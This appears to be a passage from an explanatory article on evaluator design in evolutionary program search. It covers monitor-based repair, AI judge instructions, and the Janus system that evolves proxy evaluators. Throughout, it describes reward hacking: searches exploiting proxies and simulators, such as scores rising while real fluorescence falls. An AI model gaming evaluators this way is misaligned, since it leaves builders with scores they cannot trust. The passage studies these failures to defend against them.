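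These figures are less conclusive than they look, because the monitor used in training also decided which passes counted as clean. If a model learned a trick missing from the list, its passes would still count as clean. The total pass rate was lower with the monitor, at about 61% compared with 69% without it. A builder should expect a similar drop after a successful repair.

Adding more rules doesn't always help either. In another experiment, the team revised the instructions for an AI judge that picked the best of several programs. Its accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over three revisions, then fell to 59.6% when the team added long lists of prohibited commands and further procedures. According to the paper, a judge that gives everything a low score can also stop learning, for the same reason as a test that nobody passes.

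The argument against fixed evaluators is convincing for open-ended software, where nobody can write down everything the user wants, but it doesn't apply to problems with an exact check, such as sorting networks.

### Evolving a cheap evaluator

Repeated searches are slow when each evaluation takes hours. A faster approximation, or *proxy*, can replace the real evaluator, but the search may then exploit the proxy. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a fluorescent protein. As a search moved away from the natural protein the proxy was trained on, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

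Their system, Janus, evolves the proxies alongside the candidates. A language model writes small programs that predict a candidate's score, and Janus adjusts and ranks them using results from the real evaluator. Janus then uses the best proxies to choose which candidates are worth a real evaluation. A candidate can become a parent only after it passes that evaluation, so an inaccurate proxy can waste time but can't put a bad candidate into the population. Janus also sends some candidates to the real evaluator without using the proxies, in case all of them would score a good candidate too low.

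Experiments on five problems, including battery charging and network traffic, compared Janus with a search that evolved only the candidates. Janus needed 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average to reach 99% of the other search's improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83%, with three runs per method on each problem. Without evolving proxies, the final improvement was 13% smaller on the network problem and 34% smaller on an optical one.

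The fixed real evaluator keeps Janus from drifting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator and a model that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. But Janus treats the real evaluator's scores as final, so it can't repair an exploit in that evaluator. If Janus had used the original solar simulator, its proxies would probably have learned that floating panels score well and recommended more of them.

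Evaluations that need less compute do make it easier to repeat the search after a repair, and builders also use these repeated searches to decide when to stop. The calculation for held-out scenarios applies to whole searches too. At 95% confidence, the chance that the next search will produce an exploit could still be as high as 26% after ten independent searches without one, and about 5% after 60. Both figures assume that the builder would recognise an exploit on inspection, and that later searches are no more powerful than the ones already run.
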